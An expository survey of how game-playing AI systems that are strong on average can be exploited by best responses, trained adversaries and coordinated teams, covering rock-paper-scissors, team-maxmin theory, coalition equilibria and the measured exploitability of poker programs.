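# Exploiting AI systems that are strong on average: coordinated opponents in games and in deployment

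## Average strength, worst-case strength and coordinated opponents

A game-playing AI system can beat almost everyone it meets and still have a weakness that an opponent can reliably exploit. Its win rate is an average over the opponents it happened to face, most of whom were playing normally. Someone who has studied the system and wants only to beat it is a different kind of opponent, and a group of such people who share what they find is different again. Game theorists and machine-learning researchers therefore distinguish *average-case performance*, which is how well a system does against its usual opponents, from *worst-case performance*, which is how well it does against the opponent best suited to beat it. Average-case performance is typically expressed as a win rate or a rating.

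Rock-paper-scissors shows how players with the same average strength can differ in worst-case strength. Suppose a win scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Any player breaks even on average against an opponent who throws at random. Against an opponent who always throws paper, a player who throws rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each loses 40% of the games, wins 30% and ties the rest, for an average loss of 0.1 points a game. A player who always throws rock loses a full point a game to the same opponent, which is ten times as much.

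*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) reports the average and worst-case results of 43 programs, mostly from old competitions, in matches of 1,000 throws. The simplest programs ignore the opponent (one always throws rock), while many of the more elaborate ones use past throws to predict the next. A program called PHASENBOTT gains an average of 232 points a match across the field but loses 112 a match to the opponent it does worst against. GREENBERG, which won one of the competitions, gains an average of 288 and loses no more than about 4 to any opponent. These worst cases understate how much the programs can lose, because they cover only opponents already in the field. When Lanctot and colleagues trained new programs against each entry separately, the average worst loss rose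 from 316 points to 420.

### Best responses and exploitability

A *best response* is the strategy that scores highest against one given, fixed strategy. Against the 40-30-30 player it is paper every time. *Exploitability* is how much a strategy loses to its best response, compared with what optimal play would secure. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, define it for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss (zero-sum games):

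exploitability(σ) = *v* − *u*(σ, *b*(σ))

Here σ is the strategy being evaluated, *b*(σ) is the best response to it, and *u* is the average payoff to the player using σ. The value of the game, *v*, is the average payoff that an optimal player can guarantee against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors *v* is 0, so the 40-30-30 player has an exploitability of 0 − (−0.1) = 0.1, and the all-rock player has an exploitability of 1.

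Throwing each option a third of the time brings the figure down to 0. Two players who both do this are in a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no single player gains by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy has no exploitable weakness. The definition does not cover several players who change strategy together, and guarantees against coalitions are harder to obtain. The uniform thrower also only breaks even on average against the all-rock player. To profit from opponents' habits, a program has to depart from equilibrium, which gives them a weakness to exploit in turn.

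A strong opponent is usually not a best response. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues trained a program to play Leduc poker, a toy version of poker, and matched it against a near-optimal player. The program lost 0.72 points a hand. Its best response would have taken about 2.39 points a hand, slightly more than a best response takes from a player who picks moves at random. Because the near-optimal player guards against every opponent, it leaves most of this program's mistakes unpunished. That match alone would have made the program look much sounder than it was. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weak test opponents can mislead too, because a fixed set of them can reward brittle programs that have merely learned their quirks.

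Exploitability does not measure how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a fine chess program with a single losing line is as exploitable as one that always resigns, since a best response beats both every time. They suggest also measuring this difficulty, for instance by how much training an attacker needs. For human opponents, this may be more useful than exploitability, because people have to find the winning line themselves.

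Nobody can calculate an exact best response in a game as large as Go, so researchers train a program against one *target system* and reward it only for beating that system. Such a *trained adversary* may play badly against other opponents. Its score against the target is a lower bound on the target's exploitability, because a better attacker might score higher.

### Self-play and what it leaves out

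Many of the strongest game-playing systems learned by *self-play*, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, but real training runs are not guaranteed to, and they can leave weaknesses even though the opponent improves along with the learner. In rock-paper-scissors, which is *non-transitive* (rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, yet paper beats rock), a learner that trains only against its latest self can cycle through the three moves indefinitely. It learns paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, and by then it has lost its answer to rock. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this problem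 as overfitting to a single opponent and forgetting how to beat earlier ones. The usual remedy is to keep old versions in the pool of training opponents.

A program can nonetheless become very strong on average. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for an online strategy game in which players raise armies on a largely hidden map and try to capture each other's base. The program learned purely by playing against its current self. Over two months on the public ladder, it won 946 of 1,147 rated one-on-one games (82.5%) and came first in all ten weekly standings. It also leads by 189 games to 67 against the player the community considers the best of all time. These figures all measure average-case strength. A rating combines results against many opponents into one number, so it would not reflect a weakness that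 none of them happened to find.

Similar weaknesses appear in other highly rated programs. In work on the fighting game Street Fighter, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that human players beat the top-rated programs "rather consistently" with simple tactics, such as a defensive posture and well-timed low kicks.

Connect Four allows a more exact check, because a solver can work out the true value of every position. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained a program by self-play combined with a search through possible continuations, the method behind the chess and Go program AlphaZero. Its moves matched the solver's best choice 78.5% of the time over 60 games. Every game contained a mistake, and the first typically came in the opening moves. On positions reached by random play, the match rate fell to 59%. The solver ranks fast wins above slow ones,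 so some of these misses did not affect the result, but in a sample game the position changed repeatedly between won, drawn and lost. An opponent can exploit a mistake only by knowing how to reach it and what to do next.

One place to look for weaknesses is *off-distribution play*, meaning moves or situations that were rare or absent in the system's training. Strange play alone is often not enough to win, as *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) found with simulated robots. In one of its games, a runner tries to get past a blocker. An ordinary trained blocker won 47% of the time. A trained adversary won 86% by collapsing into contorted positions on the ground and never standing up. Yet a blocker that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1%. (In a penalty-kick game, random and limp opponents won as often as 30% to 50% of the time.) So the runner coped with most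 odd behaviour but failed against a particular kind that somebody had to search for.

### Two players, two teams, or shifting alliances

Generals.io offers the three main settings under the same rules. In the one-on-one game, the two players have exactly opposed aims, as in chess or Go, so the exploitability formula applies directly.

In the two-against-two game, allies can pool their armies and share the result, and a side loses only when both its bases have fallen. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study two-team games of this general type in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*. In these games, teammates have identical payoffs but may have different information, and they can agree on a plan before play but cannot talk during it. Their examples include bridge and poker with colluding players. A team may also face a lone opponent, as the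 two defenders do in the card play of bridge. *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (2025) notes that one can treat a team with identical payoffs and full coordination as a single player. Full coordination is hard to achieve, however, when each member sees only part of the game.

A free-for-all has no fixed teams, and the last player standing wins. Two players may benefit from leaving each other alone while they eliminate a third, but each has a reason to break the truce at the right moment. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) argue that success in such games depends on adapting to the other players, and that an unexploitable strategy, though useful against a single opponent, is the wrong goal.

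The phrase "mixed cooperative-competitive environments" comes from *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017), which also warned that programs can grow strong by overfitting to their competitors and then fail when the competitors change. Usage has varied since. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) defines mixed-motive settings as those where players have individual rewards and reasons both to cooperate and to compete, which fits the free-for-all best. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also counts two opposed teams whose members cooperate among themselves. The broader meaning is better for studying coordinated opponents because it covers team games and games of shifting alliances, and leaves out only contests between two lone players with opposed aims.

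### What a team can do that a lone opponent cannot

People can coordinate against an AI system even in a two-player game. A hundred people who each play a Go program alone and compare notes afterwards are effectively a team, although they never play in the same game.

Coordinated opponents can divide the search for weaknesses. Suppose that one line of play in a hundred beats the system. A lone player working through the list needs about 50 games on average to find it. If a hundred people each pick a line at random, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them finds it in the first round. If they split the list between them, they are certain to find it. Real weaknesses are not listed in advance, so this is only an illustration, but it separates the benefit of having more players from the benefit of organising them. The search is likely to be long. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go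 AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) observes that self-play will tend to have found the easy exploits already and trained the system out of them.

A coordinated team has to find a weakness only once. If one member can explain the winning line, the others can use it without repeating the work. A program can also find the weakness for them. Go experts learned to beat superhuman programs by copying an adversary program trained to do so. A weakness that only a computer can target accurately is of little use to a group of people, because they have to understand the exploit and carry it out themselves.

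Acting in step, by contrast, requires several seats in the same game. Hughes and colleagues analyse a three-player game, Odd One Out, in which each player picks one of two actions. A player whose pick differs from both of the others takes the whole prize, and if all three agree they share it. If one player makes the same pick every round and both opponents always pick the opposite, that player takes everything. The independently learning programs they studied drifted towards this outcome. If the two opponents instead mix their picks independently at the best possible rate, each gets three eighths of the prize on average. If they take turns, with one matching the first player while the other differs, one of them wins every round and each gets half on average.

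Taking turns works because the third player never adapts. Against an opponent who adapts, the pair would want *shared randomness*, a random signal that both can see and the opponent cannot. This would let them vary their play together without becoming predictable. *Coordination in Adversarial Sequential Team Games via Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that a team with such a signal can do arbitrarily better than the same players randomising separately.

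Finally, a team can keep learning while the system stays the same. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining does not introduce new faults. A frozen system can still randomise and react to its opponent, but the rule behind its reactions does not change, so an exploit that works will keep working. Opponents may still fail to find one. Straka and colleagues ran one unchanged version of their Generals.io program for two months, with public recordings of every game, and there is no sign in its standings that anyone found a reliable way to beat it. However, ladder players compete with one another for rank, so this was not an organised search for exploits.

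How much these advantages help in practice is an empirical question, and the kinds of evidence differ widely. Theory establishes what a player can guarantee against one opponent or against a coalition. Researchers use exact calculation and trained adversaries to measure how much particular systems can lose. Matches against human teams, case reports of deployed agents and red-team competitions, in which organisers invite people to attack a system, show what people achieve.

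## Theory: what equilibrium play guarantees against one opponent and against a coalition

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent. Suppose that two players are in equilibrium and the first averages *v* a game. By definition, the second player cannot gain by changing strategy alone. Anything the first player loses, the second gains, so no change by the second can push the first player's average below *v*. This holds even if the first player publishes the strategy in advance. All equilibria of the game have the same value, so the guarantee does not depend on which one the opponent has in mind.

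The proof fails with three players. One player's loss may go to either of two opponents, so a player who leaves the equilibrium can hurt a second player without gaining. *Nash Equilibria in the Showcase Showdown game with unlimited spins* (2025) gives an example from a game show in which contestants spin a wheel and try to get the highest total without going over 1. A contestant who leaves the equilibrium, even by mistake, can lower the other contestants' chances as well. Two opponents who change strategy together may gain a great deal.

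### Three players and a coin

Three players each pick A or B. A player whose choice differs from the other two loses 1 to each of them, and if all three agree, nobody loses anything. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used a game of this kind to show how sharply three-player games differ from two-player ones.

Suppose that everyone picks at random with equal odds. Any given player is alone a quarter of the time and loses 2, sides with exactly one other player half the time and wins 1, and agrees with both in the remaining quarter. The average is

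¼ × (−2) + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 0.

The other two players are equally likely to pick either letter, so the average stays at 0 whether the player picks A, B or any mixture. No player gains by changing strategy alone, so random play is a Nash equilibrium.

Now suppose two of the players share a coin that the third cannot see, and both pick A on heads and B on tails. The third player matches them half the time and loses nothing, and is alone the other half and loses 2. The average loss is 1 a round, and no choice of letters can reduce it because the third player cannot predict the coin. Each partner gains ½ a round on average. Each partner's play, viewed alone, is as random as in the equilibrium, so an observer could detect the collusion only by noticing that the two always agree.

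The partners do much worse if each has to randomise separately. Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities with which they pick A, let *s* = *p* + *q*, and suppose that *s* is at least 1, so that A is the more common letter overall. (The other case is the same with the letters swapped.) A third player who picks A averages

−2(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) + *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = 3*s* − 4*pq* − 2.

Since 4*pq* is at most *s*², this is at least (*s* − 1)(2 − *s*), which is nonnegative when *s* is between 1 and 2. A third player who knows which letter is more common therefore never loses on average, so the partners cannot guarantee themselves any gain.

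That defence requires the third player to know something about the other two. If the third player keeps picking at random, as the equilibrium prescribes, the partners can beat it without a coin by both picking A every time. The third player is then alone in half the rounds and loses 1 point on average. It does even worse if it favours one letter, because the partners can both pick the other. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Equal Share*, analyse the same game with payments half as large. They find that the third player loses ½ when it has to commit first and breaks even when it can respond to opponents who randomise independently. A frozen system that ignores its opponents' habits has in effect committed first, so it loses even to partners who just agree to always pick the same letter. To beat a system that adapts, the partners have to coordinate in secret.

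The third player can lose even without collusion. "Everyone picks A" and "everyone picks B" are also equilibria of this game. Ge and colleagues note that a player who follows one of them may meet two opponents who follow the other. That player then loses 2 every round.

### Teams with and without a shared signal

Von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, studied the general problem from the coalition's side. A team whose members all receive the same payoff plays a zero-sum game against one adversary. The teammates can agree beforehand how often each of them will use each action, but they have to draw their actions separately. In a *team-maxmin equilibrium*, they choose these separate mixtures to make their guaranteed payoff as large as possible:

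max over *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁ of [ min over *y* of *U*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁, *y*) ]

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₙ₋₁ are the teammates' mixed strategies, *y* is the adversary's strategy, *U* is the team's average payoff, and *n* is the number of players, including the adversary. If the two partners in the coin game pool their winnings, their team-maxmin value is 0, as calculated above for partners who randomise separately.

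Von Stengel and Koller proved that any such team strategy, paired with a suitable response by the adversary, is a Nash equilibrium of the whole game. No other equilibrium is better for the team, as Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games*, and some are far worse.

A number-matching game in *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2017) shows how much a shared signal can help a team. Two teammates and an adversary each pick a number from 1 to 10, and the team scores 1 if all three numbers match and 0 otherwise. With a shared signal, the teammates can pick the same random number every round. Any number the adversary picks then matches theirs one time in ten, so the team is guaranteed 1/10 on average. Without a signal, each teammate has to match the adversary's number independently,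 and the best guarantee is 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100. Avoiding some numbers would not help, because the adversary could pick one of those and the team would score 0.

The same game has an equilibrium in which the team scores 0. Both teammates always pick 1 and the adversary always picks 2. If only one teammate switches to 2, the team still scores 0, although it would win every round if both switched.

Basilico and colleagues call the ratio of the coordinated guarantee to the uncoordinated one the *price of uncorrelation*. It is 10 in this example. With a third teammate it would be 100, because the uncoordinated guarantee would drop to 1/1,000 while the coordinated one would stay at 1/10. In general, for *n* players with *m* actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, the highest possible price is *m*^(*n*−2).

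The upper limit comes from converting the team's best coordinated plan into independent play. One teammate plays each action as often as the plan does, and each of the others picks evenly among the actions that the plan ever gives them. Every combination in the plan then still occurs with at least 1/*m*^(*n*−2) of its original probability. Payoffs are never negative, so new combinations cannot subtract from the expected payoff, and the team keeps at least that fraction of its guarantee.

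In a game with several moves, the team's guarantee also depends on when teammates can communicate. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2017) distinguishes three cases. Teammates with no device randomise separately, as in the original team-maxmin equilibrium. With a *correlation device* (also called a coordination device in later papers), they receive a jointly drawn plan before the game starts that tells each of them what to do in every situation. With a *communication device*, they can also share what they see during play. The team's guarantee stays the same or rises from each case to the next.

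A team that can communicate during the game can do much better than one that can only plan in advance. Suppose the adversary picks one of ten numbers, one teammate sees it but takes no action, and the other has to guess it. With only a plan made in advance, the team wins one time in ten, but if the teammates can talk during the game, they win every time. Colluding card players who have only agreed on tactics are limited to advance planning, while those who keep a phone line open can communicate during play.

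These guarantees apply to teammates with identical payoffs. *Considering the Difference in Utility Functions of Team Players in Adversarial Team* (2025) treats a coordinated team as a single player under this condition. People who collude often share only some of their interests, so their coalition is less reliable than the theoretical one.

### When coordination is worth little

The worst case comes from a game built to produce it. Basilico and colleagues also measured the price of uncorrelation in games with randomly generated payoffs, using 100 games of each size. With three players and many actions, it levelled off at about 1.15, and it stayed close to 1 even with five players. The main exception in their experiments was a class of games modelled on firms that compete on price, where coordination became more important as the number of actions grew. Celli and Gatti also found very small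 losses in random games with several moves.

Random payoffs are a poor guide to any particular game, however, and two results help explain when coordination helps. Orzech and Rinard (2023), in *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games*, study travellers who cross a road network while interceptors try to raise their costs. In this game, the ratio of the travellers' cost without coordination to their cost with it grows at most in proportion to the number of travellers, whereas the general limit on that ratio grows exponentially. With ten separate routes and two travellers, the ratio is 1.9, compared with a general limit of 10. Orzech and Rinard attribute the difference to the interceptors' limited power. Interceptors can slow a traveller down but cannot block the road, whereas the adversary in the number game reduces the team's score to zero whenever one teammate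 misses.

Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals (2026), in *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games*, analyse a team that faces several adversaries, such as rangers who guard a park against several poachers. Each poacher's payoff depends on what the rangers do and on the poacher's own choice, but not on the other poachers. The poachers gain nothing by coordinating their actions, because their total payoff is the sum of these individual payoffs and its average depends only on how often each poacher takes each action. By the same reasoning, a hundred people who attack separate copies of an AI system can benefit from sharing what they learn, but coordinating through a secret signal would help them only if one person's success depends on what another does at that moment.

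The order in which the sides commit can matter as much as the signal. Schulman and Vazirani (2019), in *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games*, study games between two teams whose members all randomise separately. In one of these games, each player picks 0 or 1. If only one team is unanimous, it wins. If both are, they play matching pennies (one team wins if their choices match and the other if they differ). If neither is, they tie. With two players on each team, the team that commits first can do no better than have each member pick 0 or 1 with equal probability. The other team can then pick unanimously and win three quarters of the games. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the second team's expected score is ½ and the first team's is −½.

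The difference between going first and going second is therefore 1 for teams of two. It is 0 for single players and approaches 2, the full width of the scale, as teams grow. A frozen team of AI agents that randomise separately always goes first in this sense, because its opponents can study it before they choose.

### What a lone player can still secure

Ge and colleagues look for a weaker guarantee that a single player might achieve against several opponents. They consider symmetric games, in which the rules treat all players alike, with *n* players and a fixed total payoff *C*. An *equal share* is an average payoff of *C*/*n*, which is 0 in the three-player game.

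They prove that even this is impossible in some games when the opponents' strategies differ. An example is the three-player game with the payments reversed, so that the lone player collects 1 from each of the others. If one opponent always picks A and the other always picks B, the learner must match one of them and pay the other, so it loses 1 every round even if it knows exactly what both will do. The opponents need no shared randomness to do this.

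The learner may also be unable to get an equal share when the opponents all use the same strategy but can change it from round to round. In the original three-player game, both opponents can pick whichever letter the learner is less likely to pick, so the learner loses at least 1 a round on average. This works against any strategy the learner fixes in advance.

A learner can secure an equal share if all its opponents use the same strategy and that strategy does not change too quickly. It only has to copy them, because players who all behave alike in a symmetric game get the same average payoff. But unlike in a two-player zero-sum game, the learner has to model its opponents to find out what their strategy is. For example, it must pick A against two opponents who always pick A and B against two who always pick B, so no fixed mixture breaks even against both pairs.

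Ge and colleagues give methods for doing this. Against fixed opponents, the learner can gradually shift towards the actions that would have scored best so far. Its average shortfall from an equal share shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so playing a hundred times as many games cuts it to a tenth. Against opponents who change somewhat faster, the learner can repeat what one of them did in the previous game. With payoffs between −1 and 1, its average shortfall is then at most (*V* + 1)/*T*, where *T* is the number of games and *V* is the total amount by which the opponents' changes shift the learner's payoffs. If *V* is 100 over 10,000 games, the learner falls short by at most about 0.01 per game.

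Ge and colleagues argue that large gaming platforms come close to meeting these conditions. If a platform draws opponents at random from a pool of *N* players, facing them is almost the same as facing opponents who all play the pool's average strategy. In an *n*-player game, the average payoff differs by at most 2(*n* − 2)²/*N*, which is 0.002 for three players and a pool of 1,000. This may partly explain why systems trained largely against themselves have done well in Diplomacy and in poker with more than two players. The bound depends on opponents being drawn at random, so it doesn't cover friends who arrange to join the same table.

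In experiments, self-play sometimes failed even under the favourable conditions. Ge and colleagues set up the three-player game with two fixed opponents who each picked A 49% of the time and B 51%, so B was the right choice. Self-play from scratch settled on A in 52% of runs, while the method that modelled the opponents chose B every time. In a 30-player game designed to mislead self-play, the self-play programs lost 12.67 points a game on average, while the modelling method won 1. Yet in the three-player game the modelling method was exactly as exploitable as self-play. It had learned always to pick B, so it would incur the full penalty every round against two new opponents who always picked A.

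### Equilibria meant to resist coalitions

Game theorists have also tried to build coalitions into the definition of equilibrium. In a *strong equilibrium*, no group of players can change strategies together in a way that benefits every member. Few games have one. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026) illustrate the problem with the prisoner's dilemma in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*. Two players get 0.6 each if both cooperate and 0.2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. This game has no strong equilibrium, because a player who cooperates can always gain by defecting alone, and two players who both defect can gain by switching to cooperation together.

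The three-player game has no strong equilibrium either. Whatever the third player's mixture, the other two can average at least ½ each by both picking the letter that the third picks less often. Some pair can therefore gain by switching together unless at least two players already average ½ or more. In that case, the third loses at least 1 on average. But a player facing two independent opponents can always break even by switching alone, so the third player would switch.

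A *coalition-proof equilibrium* has to resist only those joint changes of strategy that the players involved would have no reason to break. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is coalition-proof because each player would break an agreement to cooperate. In the game-show example, likewise, all the contestants would do better than in equilibrium if they agreed not to be greedy, but each would then have a reason to cheat. Some games with as few as three players lack even this weaker kind of equilibrium.

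Liu and colleagues say the difficulty arises because one player can belong to several possible coalitions with conflicting aims. In the three-player game, the partners who share a coin win ½ each and the third player loses 1. The loser can offer one of the partners ¾ a round to change sides. The new pair wins 1 in total, so the former loser keeps ¼. The deserted partner can then make a similar offer.

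A game may have no fully stable arrangement, so Liu and colleagues look for the one that gives coalitions the least to gain. They define *coalition exploitability* as the largest average gain per member that any coalition can make when its members change their actions together. An arrangement that minimises it always exists. In the three-player game the minimum is ½, and random play, the ordinary equilibrium, achieves it. That equilibrium is therefore as resistant to coalitions as possible in this game, but two colluding players can still take 1 a round from the third.

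### Computing a strategy and finding one

Strong team strategies can be very hard to compute. Anagnostides and colleagues explain that the team-maxmin equilibrium is intractable in general, even approximately. Finding some approximate Nash equilibrium is much easier, and their method does it efficiently for a team that faces one adversary. Maddila and colleagues extend this to several independent adversaries. But the equilibrium found may be bad for the team, like the one in the number game that is worth nothing. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) shows that finding an equilibrium to high precision is hard even with two teammates and one adversary, because such games can encode another hard equilibrium problem.

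The difficulty of computing a coordinated team's best strategy depends largely on what the teammates cannot see. Carminati and colleagues treat a team as one player who knows the first teammate's cards when acting for that teammate but has to forget them when acting for the second. They convert the game into an equivalent one without forgetting, which standard methods can solve. The size of the converted game is at most proportional to |*H*|(*b* + 1)^(*k*+1), where |*H*| is the number of positions in the original game, *b* is the largest number of options at any move, and *k* measures how much the teammates' information differs. With three options a move, each extra unit of *k* multiplies this limit by four. Teammates who can talk throughout the game avoid this problem, and Celli and Gatti show that their best strategy is comparatively easy to compute. Full communication also gives a team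 its highest guarantee.

Learning programs can fail to learn coordinated play even in tiny games. *Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies* (Cacciamani, Celli and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of the number game with two options, where coordination raises the team's guarantee from a quarter of the prize to half. Programs that choose their actions separately cannot reach the higher figure, however long they train. Cacciamani and colleagues gave the teammates a common random signal at the start of each game and trained them to attach a meaning to it. These programs learned to coordinate in games where earlier methods had failed.

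These results cannot show whether real people would find such strategies. The hardness results concern the best strategy in the most difficult games, but a group of people needs only a good enough strategy for the game it is playing. A strategy like "both of us always pick A" takes no calculation. On the other hand, the models assume that teammates trust each other, keep their signal secret and carry out the plan without mistakes. A team's guarantee holds whatever its opponent does, but to win more than that, the team has to learn how its particular opponent plays. The team models do not describe how people would do this.

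## Calculation: how exploitable poker programs turned out to be

Poker was the first game that people play seriously in which researchers calculated the exact exploitability of strong programs. They began with heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player version in which the rules fix the size of every bet. Each player gets two private cards, five shared cards appear during the hand, and there are four rounds of betting. On each turn a player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise. The players swap seats after every hand, so two perfect players would break even. A program's exploitability is therefore the average amount a best response wins from it.

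### Computing a best response

Kuhn poker is a toy game with one king, one queen and one jack. Suppose a player holds the queen, the pot has 2 chips, and the opponent bets 1 more. The player knows that this opponent always bets with the king and bets with the jack one time in three, so a bet comes from the king three times as often as from the jack. Calling wins 3 chips a quarter of the time and loses 1 chip the rest of the time, so on average it is worth the same as folding. Calling would gain 1 chip on average if the opponent always bet with the jack, and lose 1 if the opponent never did.

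A best-response calculation repeats this reasoning over the whole tree of possible hands, working backwards from the end. It averages over the opponent's possible actions and the possible deals of the cards, and picks the action with the highest value at each of the responding player's decisions. It must pick the same action in all situations that player can't tell apart, which together are called an *information set*. The value at the start of the tree is the best response's average winnings.

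This requires visiting each state of the game only once, but limit hold'em has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states, so a computer that checked three billion a second would need ten years. In 2011, Johanson and colleagues cut the time to about a day. They saved the most time by organising the calculation around the bets and shared cards, which are all an onlooker can see. For any given sequence of bets and shared cards, a player may hold up to 1,326 different pairs of cards. The opponent cannot see which pair the player holds and plays the same way against all of them, so the program can look up the opponent's strategy once instead of up to 1,326 times. They estimate that this alone made the calculation about 110 times faster.

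Sorting hands by strength, instead of comparing every possible pair, made the scoring at the end 7.7 times faster. Treating suits as interchangeable where they make no difference shrank the game tree by a factor of 21.5. The remaining work split into 24,570 independent pieces, which 72 processors could finish in just over a day.

### The 2010 competition programs

Poker researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand, and the small blind is half that size. A program that always folds alternates between losing the big blind and losing the small blind, so it loses 750 mbb on average. Professionals think a strong player should aim to win at least 50 mbb.

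Johanson and colleagues calculated the exploitability of seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, in which Rockhopper was the top-ranked program:

| Program | Result against Rockhopper (mbb) | Exploitability (mbb) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (IRO) | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean (TBR) | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | 0 | 300 |
| GS6 | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
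| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

Four programs lost less than 10 mbb to Rockhopper, yet their exploitability ranged from 135 to 399 mbb. Rockhopper was more than twice as exploitable as either version of Hyperborean.

PULPO won the competition's bankroll event, which rewards total winnings against the whole field, despite being the second most exploitable program in the table. It always makes the same choice in the same situation, which makes it easier to exploit, but it won more from weak opponents.

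### When more training made play worse

Limit hold'em was too large for these programs to solve directly, so most of their designers solved a simplified game in which the program treats similar hands as identical. A common method was *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), in which the program plays against itself many times and shifts at each decision towards the actions that would have done better in earlier games. In a two-player zero-sum game, its average strategy over the whole run approaches a Nash equilibrium, but only of the simplified game it trains on.

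Finer groupings generally helped. The University of Alberta's programs became steadily less exploitable over four years as the groups got smaller, although earlier work on a toy poker game had shown that a finer grouping can make a program much more exploitable.

Johanson and colleagues followed two programs through billions of rounds of training. Exploitability in the full game fell quickly at first and then slowly rose, even as the programs kept improving in the simplified game. This is a form of overfitting. The opponent in the simplified game, like the program itself, cannot tell grouped hands apart, so longer training prepared the programs for an opponent they would never face in the full game.

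Training on slightly wrong payoffs could even make a program less exploitable. A program that trained as if every win paid 7% extra was exploitable for 227 mbb, compared with 235 mbb for one that trained on the true payoffs. Johanson and colleagues suggest that the distortion may hide some of the errors that grouping causes.

In 2015 a program called Cepheus essentially solved limit hold'em, so its play in that game had almost no weaknesses left to exploit. Computing the strategy took over 900 processor-years, and storing it takes 11 terabytes, according to Lisý and Bowling (2016) in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*.

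### A lower bound for no-limit hold'em

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their chips, which raises the number of decision points to around 10¹⁶⁰. No computer can walk through that tree even once. Lisý and Bowling therefore devised *local best response*, an attacker that plays ordinary hands against the program but can look up its strategy. After each of the program's actions, the attacker works out how likely the program was to act that way with every hand it might hold, just as the player with the queen did. It then picks the action with the highest expected gain, on the assumption that nobody will bet again afterwards. For a raise of *a* chips, the gain is

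*U*(*a*) = *f* × *P* + (1 − *f*) × [*w* × (*P* + *a*) − (1 − *w*) × (*c* + *a*)]

Here *P* is the number of chips in the pot, *f* is the chance the program folds, *w* is the attacker's chance of winning if it does not, and *c* is the number of chips the attacker needs to call. Suppose there are 4 chips in the pot and nothing to call. A bet of 4 that makes the program fold half the time, and wins 40% of the time otherwise, is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (0.4 × 8 − 0.6 × 4) = 2.4 chips.

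This attacker is short-sighted, so its winnings are only a lower bound on the program's exploitability, but even that bound was large. Lisý and Bowling tested four competition programs, including the second- and third-place programs from 2016, and found with 97.5% confidence that each was exploitable for more than 3,180 mbb. Folding every hand would have lost less than a quarter of that. In the 2016 competition, the margin in every match between the top three programs was less than 24 mbb.

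How much the attacker won depended heavily on when it was allowed to bet. With 56 bet sizes to choose from, it won 763 mbb from Slumbot, the 2016 runner-up, when it could bet from the start of the hand, and 3,763 mbb when it could bet only in the last two rounds. In the earlier rounds, it had been betting with too little information about Slumbot's cards. A tester who tried only the version that could bet from the start would have thought Slumbot about as exploitable as a program that always folds.

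### Grouped cards and rounded bets

No-limit programs simplified the game by grouping similar hands and considering only a handful of bet sizes. When an opponent bet some other amount, the program rounded it to one of those sizes. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) points out that treating a $101 bet as $100 does little harm, but that the right response to $150 probably differs a good deal from the right response to $100 or $200.

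Most of the competition programs' losses came from grouping cards rather than from rounding bet sizes, even though the opponent chooses the bet size and can deliberately pick an awkward one. Local best response won 4,789 mbb from the 2014 version of Hyperborean using only bet sizes from the program's own simplified game, which need no rounding. Adding unfamiliar sizes did not increase its winnings. Against the 2013 version, adding them raised its winnings by only about 300 mbb, from 4,743 mbb.

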